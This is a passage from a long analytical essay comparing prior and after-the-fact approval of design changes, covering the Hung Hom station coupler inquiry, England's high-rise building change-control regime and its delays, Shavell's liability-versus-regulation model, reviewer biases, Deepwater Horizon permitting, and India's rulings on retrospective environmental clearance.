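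| Couplers beside the beam on top of the wall, including those in Area A at one end of the station | A small sample from elsewhere, none from Area A | 68.3% weaker |
| Couplers that replaced overlapping bars in the tunnels and sidings | Incomplete records | 35% weaker, a figure comparable to that for the station's lower slab |
| Bars drilled into the wall in the south tunnels | No record of pull-out tests | No strength at all |
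| About 7% of the steel bars delivered to the site | Manufacturers' certificates but no local laboratory tests | 4% or 13% weaker, depending on the bar's diameter |

Reviewers accepted the diaphragm walls (first row) on paper because Leighton had kept detailed logs of the coupler work there. Leighton also used couplers in the slabs, but it stopped keeping such logs when it moved on to the upper slab, partly because many of its supervisors did not know that a special supervision plan for couplers existed. The plan required someone from Leighton to supervise the coupler work full-time. Leighton later argued that the plan covered only the walls.

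The assumptions in the rows on Area A and the sidings are harder to defend as engineering. The task force assumed that workmanship in Area A was as poor as elsewhere, although it had opened nothing there, and it gave no credit for the better light and easier access in the sidings. This led to strengthening in both places, so some of the extra work made up for missing evidence rather than known defects. That still seems a reasonable way to treat a builder that has failed to keep records, because assuming average workmanship would have let Leighton gain from having no forms.

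MTR staff saw water coming through a joint in the north tunnels within about two weeks of its completion. Leighton had ordered bars with parallel threads for couplers with tapered threads, so some bars engaged by only two or three threads. Leighton broke open this joint and two others and repaired them between about March and July 2018. The companies had produced no inspection forms for any of the three, so the inquiry had to work out who had inspected what from testimony that was often vague.

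### Compliance or forensic review

Hartmann and Hansford (2019) found in their *Interim Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* that the station box was safe, while the task force was still opening up concrete. The Construction Index summarised the report as finding a breach of contract in material respects but no need for rebuilding or strengthening.

The finding rested largely on spare strength. Three engineering firms agreed that the top of the upper slab had at least 40% more capacity than it needed at the wall. The bottom of the slab at the wall is always in compression, so the couplers at that level carry no tension. The slab had already borne its heaviest load, when it spanned the gap between the walls without the support of the lower slab and the columns. Trains and passengers would add less than 10%.

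The last argument resembles the claim that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, but it is much stronger because the slab's future loads would be lighter than the one it had survived. But surviving a load for a few years does not prove that the joints will last the station's intended 120-year life.

By the final hearings, the engineers disagreed about what "safe" meant. The government and Lau took what the inquiry called a compliance approach, in which a structure is safe if its design and construction meet the Buildings Ordinance and the concrete code. The government's lawyers argued that no one can meaningfully say whether a structure is safe without an objective standard. The other three experts took a forensic approach. They asked whether the structure as it stood could do its job, using the concrete's measured strength and the real loads rather than the figures a designer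 has to assume. They thought a structure could be safe without meeting every clause of the code.

The forensic approach seems better for deciding whether people are in danger. It kept the original safety margins, and the tests it relied on showed that the concrete was considerably stronger than the design required. But it works only where evidence survives. The engineers could use the concrete's real strength because somebody had tested samples and kept the results. For the missing shear links, they had to argue that the slab was strong enough with fewer.

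The compliance approach suits the separate question of whether the government should accept the work. The government had paid for a structure that met the code, with the spare strength the code requires. If a forensic review were enough for acceptance, a contractor could use up that spare strength through bad workmanship and owe nothing.

The experts' employers may also have influenced their views. MTR engaged Mike Glover, Leighton engaged Nick Southward, and the government engaged Lau. The inquiry engaged Don McQuillan, so his view that no strengthening was necessary deserves the most weight.

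### Professor Au's calculation

Francis Au, head of civil engineering at the University of Hong Kong, was the government's structural expert in the first round. He worried about the horizontal joint where crews had cast new concrete on top of the broken-down wall. In December 2018 he agreed with the other experts that the joint would not be a problem, but he wanted someone to calculate the stresses inside it. He said this would take a suitable engineer only a few days. Three of the others thought the calculation unnecessary, though they accepted that it would remove any remaining doubt.

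Hartmann and Hansford recommended a computer analysis of the stresses where the slabs met the walls, but they declared the structure safe without waiting for it. Au then did his own calculation. According to the South China Morning Post, he examined 25 construction joints and found about eight "overutilised", meaning they carried more load than they should and were at risk of cracking. The inquiry received his calculation only after it had submitted its interim report.

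The result conflicts with the prediction that Au and the others made before anyone had done the calculation. It does not show that the station might have collapsed, because design limits include a margin and the reported danger was cracking. The inquiry had promised to be "sure" before finding the station safe, so it should have waited a few days for a calculation that it considered useful.

The task force considered a stress analysis in its July 2019 report. It also looked at four places inside the joint, which nobody had submitted for approval, and found defects at two. It proposed drilling in vertical steel bars along about 60 metres of the wall. All four experts in the final round, which did not include Au, blamed the defects on workmanship. The drilling created a small risk of cutting sound steel inside the wall, as McQuillan warned, so MTR planned to drill pilot holes first.

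### Strengthening, delay and reform

The strengthening also covered about 65 metres of connections in Area A, weak spots in the slabs there, and about 150 metres of low walls in the sidings. Hartmann and Hansford expected crews to finish it by about the end of June 2020. All the experts agreed that the station would be safe and fit for purpose once this work was done. The final report adopted their conclusion but did not settle whether the work had been necessary.

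The government had said in February 2019 that it would not open the line until its safety had been assured. When the final report came out in May 2020, The Standard's *Hung Hom station safe to use* reported that the east–west line through Hung Hom would open fully by the end of 2021 and the cross-harbour section in early 2022. They opened in June 2021 and May 2022. The line had other problems too, so the couplers don't explain the whole wait.

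An inquiry of this kind cannot decide who is liable. The government blacked out parts of both reports to protect possible criminal cases. Its transport secretary, Frank Chan, said MTR and Leighton should be called to account, according to The Standard's *MTR Corp Leighton Asia called to account on Hung Hom scandal*. He and MTR's chief executive apologised, the South China Morning Post reported. China Technology, the subcontractor whose managing director led the public complaints, asked a court to quash both reports. It argued that the inquiry had no capacity to judge whether the station was safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *Whistle-blower on Hong Kong MTR construction scandal launches legal bid*.

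The inquiry recommended an extra hold point before steel fixing begins, at which the contractor and MTR would confirm that every coupler is present, exposed and undamaged. It also recommended having a designer on site and giving the government's monitoring consultant a wider role. A designer on site could have pointed out that the two Atkins reports disagreed. MTR began moving its inspection forms online, and the government promised a new department to oversee railways.

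Hartmann and Hansford also asked for an independent audit after 12 months to check that MTR and the government had carried out the recommendations. They had asked for something similar in their interim report, but a year later they knew of no action on it.

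## High-rise buildings in England: no major change before approval

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The year before, contractors had finished a refurbishment that added insulation and cladding panels to the outside walls. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which reported in 2019 and 2024, found that the panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. An earlier design had used zinc panels, but the project team switched to cheaper aluminium ones with a polyethylene core. Most of the insulation was a combustible foam, and the installer also fitted some of a second combustible foam that was not specified in the design.

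The local council's building control department had to check the refurbishment against the building regulations. The inquiry found that the department failed to do so and bore considerable responsibility for the dangerous state of the finished building. The surveyor in charge was overworked and poorly trained, and knew little about the risks of these panels. Builders did not have to wait for the council's approval before starting, so unresolved questions about the cladding did not delay the work. Requiring them to wait would have helped only if the reviewer had understood the panels.

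After the fire, the government asked Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the Health and Safety Executive, to review building regulations. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Consultation on implementing the new building control regime for higher risk buildings* (2022) traced the system to her 53 recommendations. The system covers "higher-risk" buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall, and hospitals of that height during building work. The Building Safety Regulator checks these buildings instead of the council. Builders call its approval before construction "gateway 2" and its final check before anyone moves in "gateway 3".

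### How a change gets approved

The rules on changes come from *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, in force since October 2023. Before work starts, the client (whoever the work is for) submits drawings, a fire and emergency file, a plan for controlling changes and several other documents. Once the regulator approves these, they become the agreed documents, and any departure from them is a controlled change.

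If the design team wants to rearrange the rooms in a flat, the main contractor records the change in a log, with the reasons for it, the advice the team took, the documents it affects and an explanation of how the building will still comply. The client also has the affected documents revised. Both steps must come before the work, even for a trivial change.

The contractor then classifies the change. A new layout inside a flat and a change to the ties in an internal wall are both notifiable changes, so the crew can start once the client has told the regulator. If the regulator asks for more information, the client has ten working days to supply it. Under the regulator's guidance, the client must tell the regulator about all the advice it sought, including any advice against the proposal.

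Major changes include altering the number of storeys, staircases or flats, the layout of shared corridors, or any assumption in the design's statement of compliance. Moving residents in before the work is finished also counts if the client did not plan for it in the first application. The lists of changes mostly name parts of the building, whereas US reactor owners screening their own changes have to judge whether a risk rises more than minimally. Naming parts leaves less to argue about, but it also covers improvements. Widening a staircase needs approval even though it probably makes escape easier. The regulator can also move a type of change into a stricter category for a particular project.

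For a major change, the regulator consults the fire service where fire rules apply and normally has six weeks to decide. It must approve the change unless the application is incomplete or too vague, or shows that the building or the way the client manages the work would break the rules. If the six weeks pass without a decision, the client has another six weeks to ask the housing secretary to decide instead. If by then the client has not asked and the regulator has not decided, the application counts as rejected.

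A client who notices a knock-on effect only after applying for a change may have to wait for two six-week reviews, one after the other. For instance, moving a staircase might mean moving a smoke vent. The client can put both changes in one application, but if it applies for the staircase alone, it cannot submit the vent change until the regulator has decided on the staircase.

A client that starts a major change before approval risks a stop notice, and breaking the building regulations is an offence under the Building Act 1984. The regulator can also order a client to leave specified work uncovered for a time, which would have been useful at Hung Hom. The regulator must inspect the finished building before it issues a completion certificate, and residents cannot move into a new building without one.

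### Replacing an insulation product

Suppose the agreed documents specify a mineral wool board for the ceiling of a basement car park, but the supplier has run out. The board has fire class A2 on a European scale that runs from A1, for materials that add nothing to a fire, down to F. The table applies the lists in *Change control*, the part of the regulations that defines each category.

| Replacement | Category | When the crew can fit it |
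|---|---|---|
| Another A2 board that meets the same design specification, where the documents specify a class of board and not one product | Recordable | Once the log and documents are up to date |
| Another A2 board that does not meet the same design specification | Notifiable | Once the client has told the regulator |
| An A1 board outside the design specification | Notifiable | Once the client has told the regulator |
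| A class B board | Major | After approval |
| Any different board, if the insulation is in an external wall | Major, on the cautious reading | After approval |

The second row is uncertain because the regulator's guidance is looser than the regulations and treats a replacement of the same or higher specification or class as recordable. The last row is also uncertain. Any change to an external wall is major, but a swap within the same design specification is recordable, and the regulations are unclear about which rule takes precedence. Given what happened at Grenfell, a contractor in doubt would do better to ask. Both substitutions at Grenfell were in external walls, so the regulator would now expect to see them in the first application or as changes.

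### Retroactive sign-off

Owners of high-rise buildings can get approval after the work is done through a regularisation certificate, but not for a major change. The regulator can require the owner to open up unauthorised work, and may issue the certificate if the work complies as it stands.

Councils issue similar certificates for ordinary buildings under the Building Regulations 2010, on easier terms. If somebody converts a loft without permission, the council can tell the owner what else the loft needs and certify it once the owner has done the extra work. On a high-rise, the regulator must reject the application if the work needs anything more, and the owner must then apply for approval of the extra work. The rules for ordinary buildings also don't bar major changes.

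Emergency repairs to a high-rise can start before approval if there is no time to apply. The client tells the regulator as soon as it reasonably can and applies for a regularisation certificate afterwards, which is the normal route for these repairs.

The bar on regularising major changes removes much of the reward for building first and seeking approval later. It could also penalise good work. At Hung Hom, the engineers considered the unapproved joint better than the approved one, but in an English block of flats the owner could not have applied to regularise it. The regulations do not specify what the owner should do next. The obvious answer is to restore the approved design, but an owner might argue that a sound, unapproved change should pass at completion, because the regulator must issue a completion certificate if the finished work complies with the building regulations and the paperwork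 is complete and accurate.

The bar applies to major changes, which the regulations mostly describe as departures from approved plans. An owner who refurbished a corridor without ever applying for approval may therefore be able to seek a certificate, while one who obtained approval and then departed from it may not. That would treat the more serious breach more leniently. The regulator might read the definition more broadly to avoid this.

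Regularisation is slow, and the regulations set no deadline for it. Dixon (2026), a housing minister, reported in the written answer *Buildings* that the regulator received 159 applications in 2025 and approved 47, after an average of 33 weeks.

### Delays to first approvals

Most complaints about the Building Safety Regulator concern the approval a project needs before it starts. The regulator's newest figures, in *Building control approval application data* (2026), cover the 12 weeks to 1 November.

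| Type of project | Legal limit | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to external walls | 8 weeks | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks |
| Health service buildings | Usually 8 weeks | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks |

The typical decision therefore still takes far longer than the limit, although applicants can agree to an extension. The figures were much worse a year earlier. In the 12 weeks to August 2025, the median decision time for new buildings was 43 weeks and the approval rate was 39% (Sims, 2026, *Building Safety Regulator clears 18,000-plus residential units at Gateway 2*).

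The approval rates leave out applications that the regulator turned away as invalid or that applicants withdrew. According to the trade body FIS (2026), there were 300 of these and 340 decisions between May and August 2026. Including them lowers the approval rate for that period from 82% to about 44%. That is still an improvement on the 31% in the regulator's early figures, which did include them.

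Slow approval is holding up many homes, but it does not explain every stalled project. In November, applications for 39,843 homes were still with the regulator. Builders were working on 24,689 homes that had passed gateway 2 and had not started another 24,833 that had also passed. Something else, perhaps finance or demand, is probably holding up many of those not yet started.

Delay is hardest to justify on safety grounds when the building is already dangerous. A US reactor owner waiting for an amendment usually keeps running the plant the regulator approved, but residents waiting for new cladding live with the old cladding. Amy Farr, who manages building safety for the property firm Workman, told Apps about student housing with serious gaps in its fire barriers, where surveys, design and approval could take well over a year (*The Building Safety Regulator has a plan to speed up remediation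 decisions*). The chair of a House of Lords committee said it "does not improve safety to delay vital remediation" (*Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*, The Construction Index).

### Who is to blame

The regulator has blamed poor applications. In *Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us*, its deputy director, Tim Galloway, told Apps about plans that did not show that the foundations could carry the building, and about a smoke control system that, by the applicant's own analysis, would have put smoke into escape routes. Such faults are much cheaper to correct in the plans than after construction.

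The regulator also accepts part of the blame. John Palmer, its operations director, told Apps that early applicants had little guidance, and that there were far more small jobs than expected. Each application needed at least a building control officer, a structural engineer and a fire engineer, many of them borrowed from other organisations.

Industry lawyers put more weight on the scope of the rules. Michael Wharfe of the law firm Devonshires said the rules had brought a disproportionate amount of common, low-risk work into the approval process, according to Inside Housing's *Experts believe minor building works and self-certification changes could cut approval delays*. The November figures partly support this, since internal refurbishment made up 54% of decisions.

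The experience with new buildings suggests that staffing mattered a great deal. In August 2025 the regulator moved applications for them to a new Innovation Unit with in-house specialists. By the following summer the median time had roughly halved, although the limits and the need for prior approval stayed the same. Applicants probably also got better at applying, so the unit may not account for all of the improvement.

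The government also took the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, a change it announced in June 2025 and completed in January 2026. Inside Housing's *BSR sets out plan to reduce delays* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the regulator adopted a plan for repairs to external walls, which aimed to bring average decision times under 12 weeks by December. The regulator looks very likely to miss that target, because the median was 32 weeks in November and even applications from 2026 were taking 22 to 26 weeks.

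Other reforms remove some work from prior approval. Since September 2026, companies laying fibre-optic cable in high-rise buildings have only had to notify the regulator afterwards, and those putting phone masts on roofs apply for a completion certificate. The government has also considered reducing paperwork for work inside flats and letting qualified installers certify their own fire doors and minor works. Tom Thurlow of the law firm Weightmans warned that less oversight could mean more breaches, which the new regime was meant to prevent. The risk looks small for cables, provided somebody seals the holes they pass through. It looks greater for fire doors, because a badly fitted door can look much like a well-fitted one.

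### Delays to changes

Much less is known about how long changes take. The regulator received 514 change requests in 2025, which may include notifiable changes, and had marked 148 as complete, but Dixon could not give an average time. In February 2026 she explained that the regulator adds changes to existing applications and does not report the time taken (Dixon (2026), in *Building Safety Regulator*).

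Better figures appeared that summer. In the 12 weeks to 31 August the regulator closed 123 requests for major changes, and the median time for new buildings was seven weeks, one week over the limit, according to Sims. So the regulator handles changes to new buildings much faster than first approvals. But 184 requests were still open, about the same as the 181 that the Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals rise in Gateway 2 approvals* had reported a month earlier. If the regulator closes about ten a week and the queue stays the same length, the average request waits about 18 weeks. The longer waits presumably affect refurbishments and hospitals, which accounted for half the open requests, or a few difficult cases.

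A week's delay can also cost more once work has started. A developer can hold off hiring a crew until the first approval arrives, but a major change may stop a crew already on site. Jonathan Stewart, an architect, told Apps about repairs to two 1960s tower blocks that should have taken two months. The team applied in January 2024 and got approval that December. Changes became necessary during the work, and change control stalled too. The work finished in July 2025, and in spring 2026 the team was still waiting for final sign-off.

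In *Beyond Gateway 2*, the construction lawyer Barley (2025) describes the difficulties developers face. If a change that the rest of the schedule depends on is rejected after six weeks, a second application can bring the delay to 12 weeks. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer must choose between waiting, with the risk of automatic rejection, and going to the housing secretary, who has no deadline. After going to the housing secretary, the developer cannot ask for the case to return to the regulator. A notifiable change can also turn into a major one after work has begun. When a manufacturer discontinues an approved product, probably neither the developer nor the contractor is at fault, so their contract has to settle who bears the risk. The fee of £189 plus £151 an hour for the regulator's staff is usually minor by comparison.

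Developers could avoid some of this by specifying products by class in the first application, so that later swaps need only a log entry. Barley's worst cases would still apply to structural changes, because English clients have no equivalent of the at-risk work that the NRC allows during construction.

There is little evidence yet on how well builders follow the rule. By the end of August, work had started on 126 new-build projects, and the regulator's inspectors had found a small number of cases where builders had departed from the agreed designs and had to do remedial work. The regulator plans to publish enforcement figures. As of early November, no new building approved at gateway 2 had reached gateway 3, the stage at which a client would have to account for an unapproved major change in a finished block.

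## The costs of approving before and after work

Builders can easily measure the cost of waiting for approval because idle crews and unsold flats appear in their accounts. The cost of reviewing a change after the work is harder to see because it arises only if the change turns out to be unsound, often years later, and it may fall on residents or neighbours instead of the builder.

### Rules before harm, payment after it

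Economists usually discuss a broader choice than when to review a design. A government can regulate, making people meet a safety standard before they do something risky, or rely on liability, letting them go ahead and making them pay for any harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared these approaches in two 1984 papers.

The argument for liability is that a builder who expects to pay for a collapse has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows the site better than an official does. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations that determine how strong this argument is: who knows more about the risk, whether the builder could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much liability and regulation each cost to run.

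In Shavell's example, a man is chopping down a tree in his backyard, and no authority could know much about the chance of it hitting the neighbour's garage. Officials may know more when assessing the danger takes medical or ecological expertise. In the nuclear cases, Edison knew far more than the NRC about its new steam generators, but at Vogtle the NRC's inspectors read the concrete code more accurately than the designers had.

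Liability also works badly when the harm could exceed what the builder owns. A firm worth £5 million that puts up an unsafe tower can lose at most £5 million, however many people die, so it has too little reason to spend money preventing a disaster. And liability fails if nobody can trace the harm to its source, or if each victim loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Defects in hidden construction work can be hard to trace because, by the time a slab cracks, the subcontractor may have closed and the records may be gone.

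Liability costs less to run than regulation because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to check everyone, including the many people who would have caused no harm. This is one of the better arguments for letting owners screen their own minor changes.

### Shavell's model

Shavell's other paper gives the argument in mathematical form. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that people can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Society would like each of them to minimise this total:

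spending on care + chance of an accident × harm

Someone who faces only liability minimises a smaller total:

spending on care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × (harm or own assets, whichever is less)

Unless a lawsuit is certain and the person can pay in full, the second total understates the harm, so the person takes too little care.

Shavell assumed that a regulator knows how potential harm varies across the population but cannot tell which person poses which risk. It must therefore set one standard for everyone, and the best one suits the average risk. People who pose small risks then spend too much on care, and people who pose large risks spend too little.

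In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Spending on care reduces the chance of an accident so quickly that even the most dangerous person should ideally spend only about $92. If the regulator acts alone, the best single standard is $86.12.

| Each person's assets | Chance of being sued | Better method if used alone | Best standard if people are also liable |
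|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last row, the most dangerous person expects to pay at most half of $60,000, and so would spend only about $80 on care without a standard. The $86.12 standard therefore makes everybody spend more than they would have chosen to. That is too much for people who would cause less than $55,000 of harm, but the standard lowers the total cost to society, and liability has no further effect. In the other two rows, the regulator does best to set a lower standard, which raises spending by the people who would otherwise spend least, and to let the threat of lawsuits lead the others to spend more than the standard requires. Shavell concluded that using regulation and liability together is generally best.

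For design changes, this suggests a fairly light review combined with full liability. The combination works only if approval does not protect the owner from lawsuits. But the US Supreme Court has held that federal approval blocks many state-law claims over the most strictly reviewed medical devices, though not over drugs.

Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot look at individual cases. Prior approval of a particular change lets the regulator do so, though this causes delay. The regulator's ignorance is therefore a weaker objection to prior approval than to general standards. Shavell also assumes that people know how much danger they pose, but relaxes this in an extension where the regulator knows something about the risk that everyone else doesn't. Regulation then does better if people badly underestimate the danger.

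Neither method quite fits retroactive sign-off, because late review happens after the work but often before any harm, when removing the change could still prevent an accident. Comparing early and late review therefore requires a different calculation.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that an owner who waits for approval loses D to delay. An owner who starts first loses, on average:

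p[q(R + E) + (1 − q)H]

Here p is the chance that the change is unsound, and q is the chance that a late reviewer orders the owner to undo an unsound change. R is the cost of removing the change, E is the harm it does before the review, and H is the harm it does if it stays.

Suppose one change in 20 is unsound (p = 0.05) and a late reviewer orders removal in 60% of those cases (q = 0.6). Removal costs £10 million, an unsound change that stays does £50 million of harm, and there is no harm before the review. Starting first then costs 0.05 × (0.6 × £10m + 0.4 × £50m), or £1.3 million, on average. If each week of delay costs £200,000, waiting is cheaper as long as the reviewer answers within about six weeks, the normal limit for a major change to an English high-rise. If the answer takes 30 weeks, waiting costs £6 million and starting first is much cheaper.

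The result also depends on how firm the late reviewer is, and on how much harm has happened by then.

| Chance that the late reviewer orders removal (q) | Cost of starting first, no earlier harm | Cost of starting first, £20m of earlier harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | £0.7m | £1.6m |
| 60% | £1.3m | £1.9m |
| 20% | £2.1m | £2.3m |

A firm reviewer makes a large difference before anyone uses the building or machine, but a smaller one once it has been in use for some time, because much of the harm may already have happened. This supports the hold point before use that the NRC and ONR both rely on during construction, when the plant holds no radioactive material.

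If the harm would fall on residents who could never recover their losses, the owner would bear only the expected removal cost of 0.05 × 0.6 × £10m, or £0.3 million. The owner would then start work before approval whenever waiting would cost more than £0.3 million, although everyone together would be better off waiting unless the delay cost more than £1.3 million. Effective liability would remove this difference, but only if the owner can pay and the victims can identify the owner.

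The biggest weakness of the formula is that it treats prior review as perfect. Suppose that an early reviewer stops an unsound change with probability c, and that nobody catches the ones that get through. Prior approval then costs D + p(1 − c)H, and its advantage over starting first, before counting the delay, is:

p[q(R + E) + (c − q)H]

If the early reviewer catches 60% of unsound changes, the same share that the late reviewer orders removed, this comes to £0.3 million, which would justify a delay of only a week and a half. If the early reviewer catches 80%, it comes to £0.8 million. So unless removal is very expensive, the case for prior approval depends mostly on early reviewers stopping more unsound changes than late ones do. At San Onofre, the vibration calculation might well have got past an NRC reviewer, so c is hard to guess even with hindsight.

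The formula has other gaps. Reviewers sometimes refuse sound changes, and an owner who expects a review may design more carefully, which would lower p. Calculating H also requires putting a monetary value on deaths.

### Are late reviewers more lenient?

Reviewers probably do approve finished work that they would have refused on paper, as critics of retroactive sign-off often say, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose a change would do £6 million of harm over its life. Revising the drawings would cost £1 million, but removing the finished work would cost £10 million. A reviewer should refuse the change before it is built, but accept it afterwards and perhaps fine the owner. The owner has then gained from building first, although the reviewer made no mistake.

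More worryingly, reviewers may also give weight to money already spent, which no decision can recover. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 would have paid to finish it. When another group was asked whether to spend $1 million on such a plane, with no mention of earlier spending, only 10 of 60 agreed.

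This is a large effect, but the people in the experiment imagined that they had spent the money themselves, whereas a regulator has usually spent nothing on the work. In an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976, business students put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves than if someone else had. The late reviewer is more like the students who took over someone else's choice. However, Christopher Olivola found in 2018 that other people's past spending also influences people's decisions. A late reviewer might therefore hesitate to waste an owner's money, though perhaps less than the owner would. Regulators who let the work start, or failed to notice it, may have their own reasons to defend it.

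Experiments on outcome bias suggest that the result of a review done after the work depends on what has happened since. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a surgeon's decision to operate and told some people that the patient had lived and others that he had died. People rated the decision as better when the patient lived, even though they knew everything the surgeon had known when deciding. A reviewer may likewise judge a change too kindly after five years without trouble, or too harshly after an accident. But five years without trouble are also some evidence about the design, so a reviewer who takes them into account isn't necessarily biased. The Nimrod's assessors went wrong by treating a weak record as a strong one.

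In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how a series of individually reasonable decisions can lower a standard. The book is about the loss of a US space shuttle in January 1986, which killed seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the designers had not expected. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When they next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not see themselves as taking a reckless risk.

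NASA reviewed the shuttle before every launch, so her account, though often cited against late approval, seems to be better evidence against judging each deviation by the previous one. An early reviewer can do that as easily as a late one. An owner who is allowed to use up a tenth of the remaining margin with each change has the same problem.

None of these experiments involved professional regulators judging the same design before and after construction, so the experiments cannot give a value for q. Reviewers who judge finished work can also be strict. At Hung Hom, they discounted the strength of joints they had not opened.

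### Deepwater Horizon: quick approvals

An early review can also fail, as it did at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas escaped up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. An investigating panel concluded that the central cause was the failure of a cement barrier in the steel pipe lining the well, according to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*.

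The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, required prior approval for every change to a well's design. BP submitted more than 10 permit applications for the Macondo well. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), one engineer in the New Orleans district office reviewed them, along with several hundred others a year. MMS staff rarely questioned applicants' predictions, and knew of no application the agency had rejected because its predictions about underground conditions looked doubtful.

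BP's applications also left out information the reviewer needed. The rules required the cement around the final section of pipe to reach at least 500 feet above the highest layer containing oil or gas. BP stated how high the cement would reach but not the height of that layer, so the reviewer could hardly have checked this. BP also did not specifically explain that it had stopped drilling early because the well had been losing drilling fluid into the surrounding rock. In several instances, MMS staff recognised that a design feature might be risky, or that a safer one was available, but did not suggest a change. They saw their job as checking compliance with specific rules, and one feared being held responsible if his advice caused problems.

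The last approval concerned "temporary abandonment", in which the crew seals a well so that the rig can leave and another can come later to produce the oil. On 16 April BP asked to set a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet. BP said the deeper plug would protect a fitting at the top of the well. According to the commission's main report, *Deep Water* (2011), an MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to check that the deeper plug would be as safe as the rules required.

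BP then changed the procedure again. In the approved version, the crew would test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding before replacing the heavy drilling mud in the upper part with seawater. Following instructions that BP sent to the rig on the morning of 20 April, the crew replaced the mud first and then ran the test. BP apparently did not submit the new sequence to MMS.

MMS did not see other important choices because its rules did not require BP to disclose them. BP did not have to report that it was using foamed cement or submit its laboratory tests, some of which had shown that the mixture was unstable. The rules also did not cover centralisers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, and BP used fewer than its cement contractor's computer model called for. The rules did not require the pressure test, although BP had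 told MMS that it would run one.

It is hard to say that the changed order caused the blowout. The approved version had a larger weakness, which the new one kept. In both, the crew would remove mud that was holding back the oil and gas before setting the plug that would back up the cement at the bottom. The crew's test on the day also showed that the well was leaking, but BP's supervisors on the rig misread the result.

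D and probably c were close to zero at Macondo. MMS approved the plug quickly because it checked very little. A faster answer is therefore an improvement only if the reviewer still has the time and information to refuse. After the blowout, the government began requiring operators to run the pressure test and submit their test procedures in advance. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill doubted that more rules or inspectors would be enough. Its lawyers traced all the technical failures to poor management, including the lack of any formal way to assess the risk of late changes.

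Macondo also counts against relying on liability alone. The harm was fairly easy to trace, and BP could pay for it, though the spill eventually cost the company more than $60 billion. On Shavell's basic model, BP had nearly the right incentive to take care, but its staff on the well did not appreciate the risk. His extension, in which people underestimate the danger, fits the case better, except that the regulator did not understand the danger either.

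### India: clearance after the building has started

India's Supreme Court has spent the past two years deciding whether a government may grant environmental clearance to projects that started without it. These clearances concern a project's effect on its surroundings and do not certify that a structure is safe, but the timing problem is similar because the assessment is supposed to influence whether and how the project goes ahead.

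A 2006 notification requires large mines, factories, ports and building projects to get clearance before work begins, after an assessment, public consultation and expert review. Many projects started without clearance. In 2017 the government gave existing violators a single six-month window to apply, on condition that they paid for the damage and repaired it. In 2021 the environment ministry set up a standing procedure for such cases through an office memorandum, a type of administrative instruction.

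The Mumbai environmental group Vanashakti challenged the memorandum, and in May 2025 Justices Abhay Oka and Ujjal Bhuyan struck down both measures. They held that approval after the fact was "alien to environmental jurisprudence" and that those who had built illegally could not appeal to fairness. Property developers sought a review, warning that the judgment would lead to the demolition of projects worth more than 200 billion rupees, including hospitals and bridges, according to the Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court shuts one door on retrospective green clearances*.

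On 18 November 2025 the court recalled its May judgment by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *The Law Comes Full Circle*, the majority objected that the judgment had not considered two earlier decisions by benches of equal rank. The court left a new bench to decide whether the two measures were valid.

Justice Bhuyan dissented, calling late clearance "anathema" to environmental law (Tripathi, *Supreme Court judge says ex post facto clearance goes against environmental law*). He also argued that the court could not use the polluter-pays principle to override the principle of preventing harm before it happens. According to Mongabay India's *Supreme Court rolls back order banning post facto environmental clearance* (2025), he noted that the ministry responsible for clearances had not contested the May judgment, and asked why the court seemed so keen to help violators.

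The new bench ruled on 29 July 2026 that clearance must normally come before work starts, and that a project without it remains liable to closure and, where necessary, demolition, even if its owner has paid a penalty. The Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III* reports that the bench upheld the 2017 window because that window covered only projects already in breach on a fixed date. The bench quashed the 2021 memorandum, calling it "a perpetual amnesty scheme". The government may create another exception only through a formal notification under the Environment (Protection) Act, limited in scope and justified by an exceptional public interest.

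The judges nevertheless let the clearances already granted under both measures stand, unless someone challenges one on other grounds. The affected projects included a 962-bed hospital and an airport. The judges reasoned that demolishing and rebuilding them after a fresh assessment would do more environmental harm than it prevented. This argument rests on the removal cost R, which here includes pollution as well as money. It is convincing for a finished hospital that could have obtained clearance anyway.

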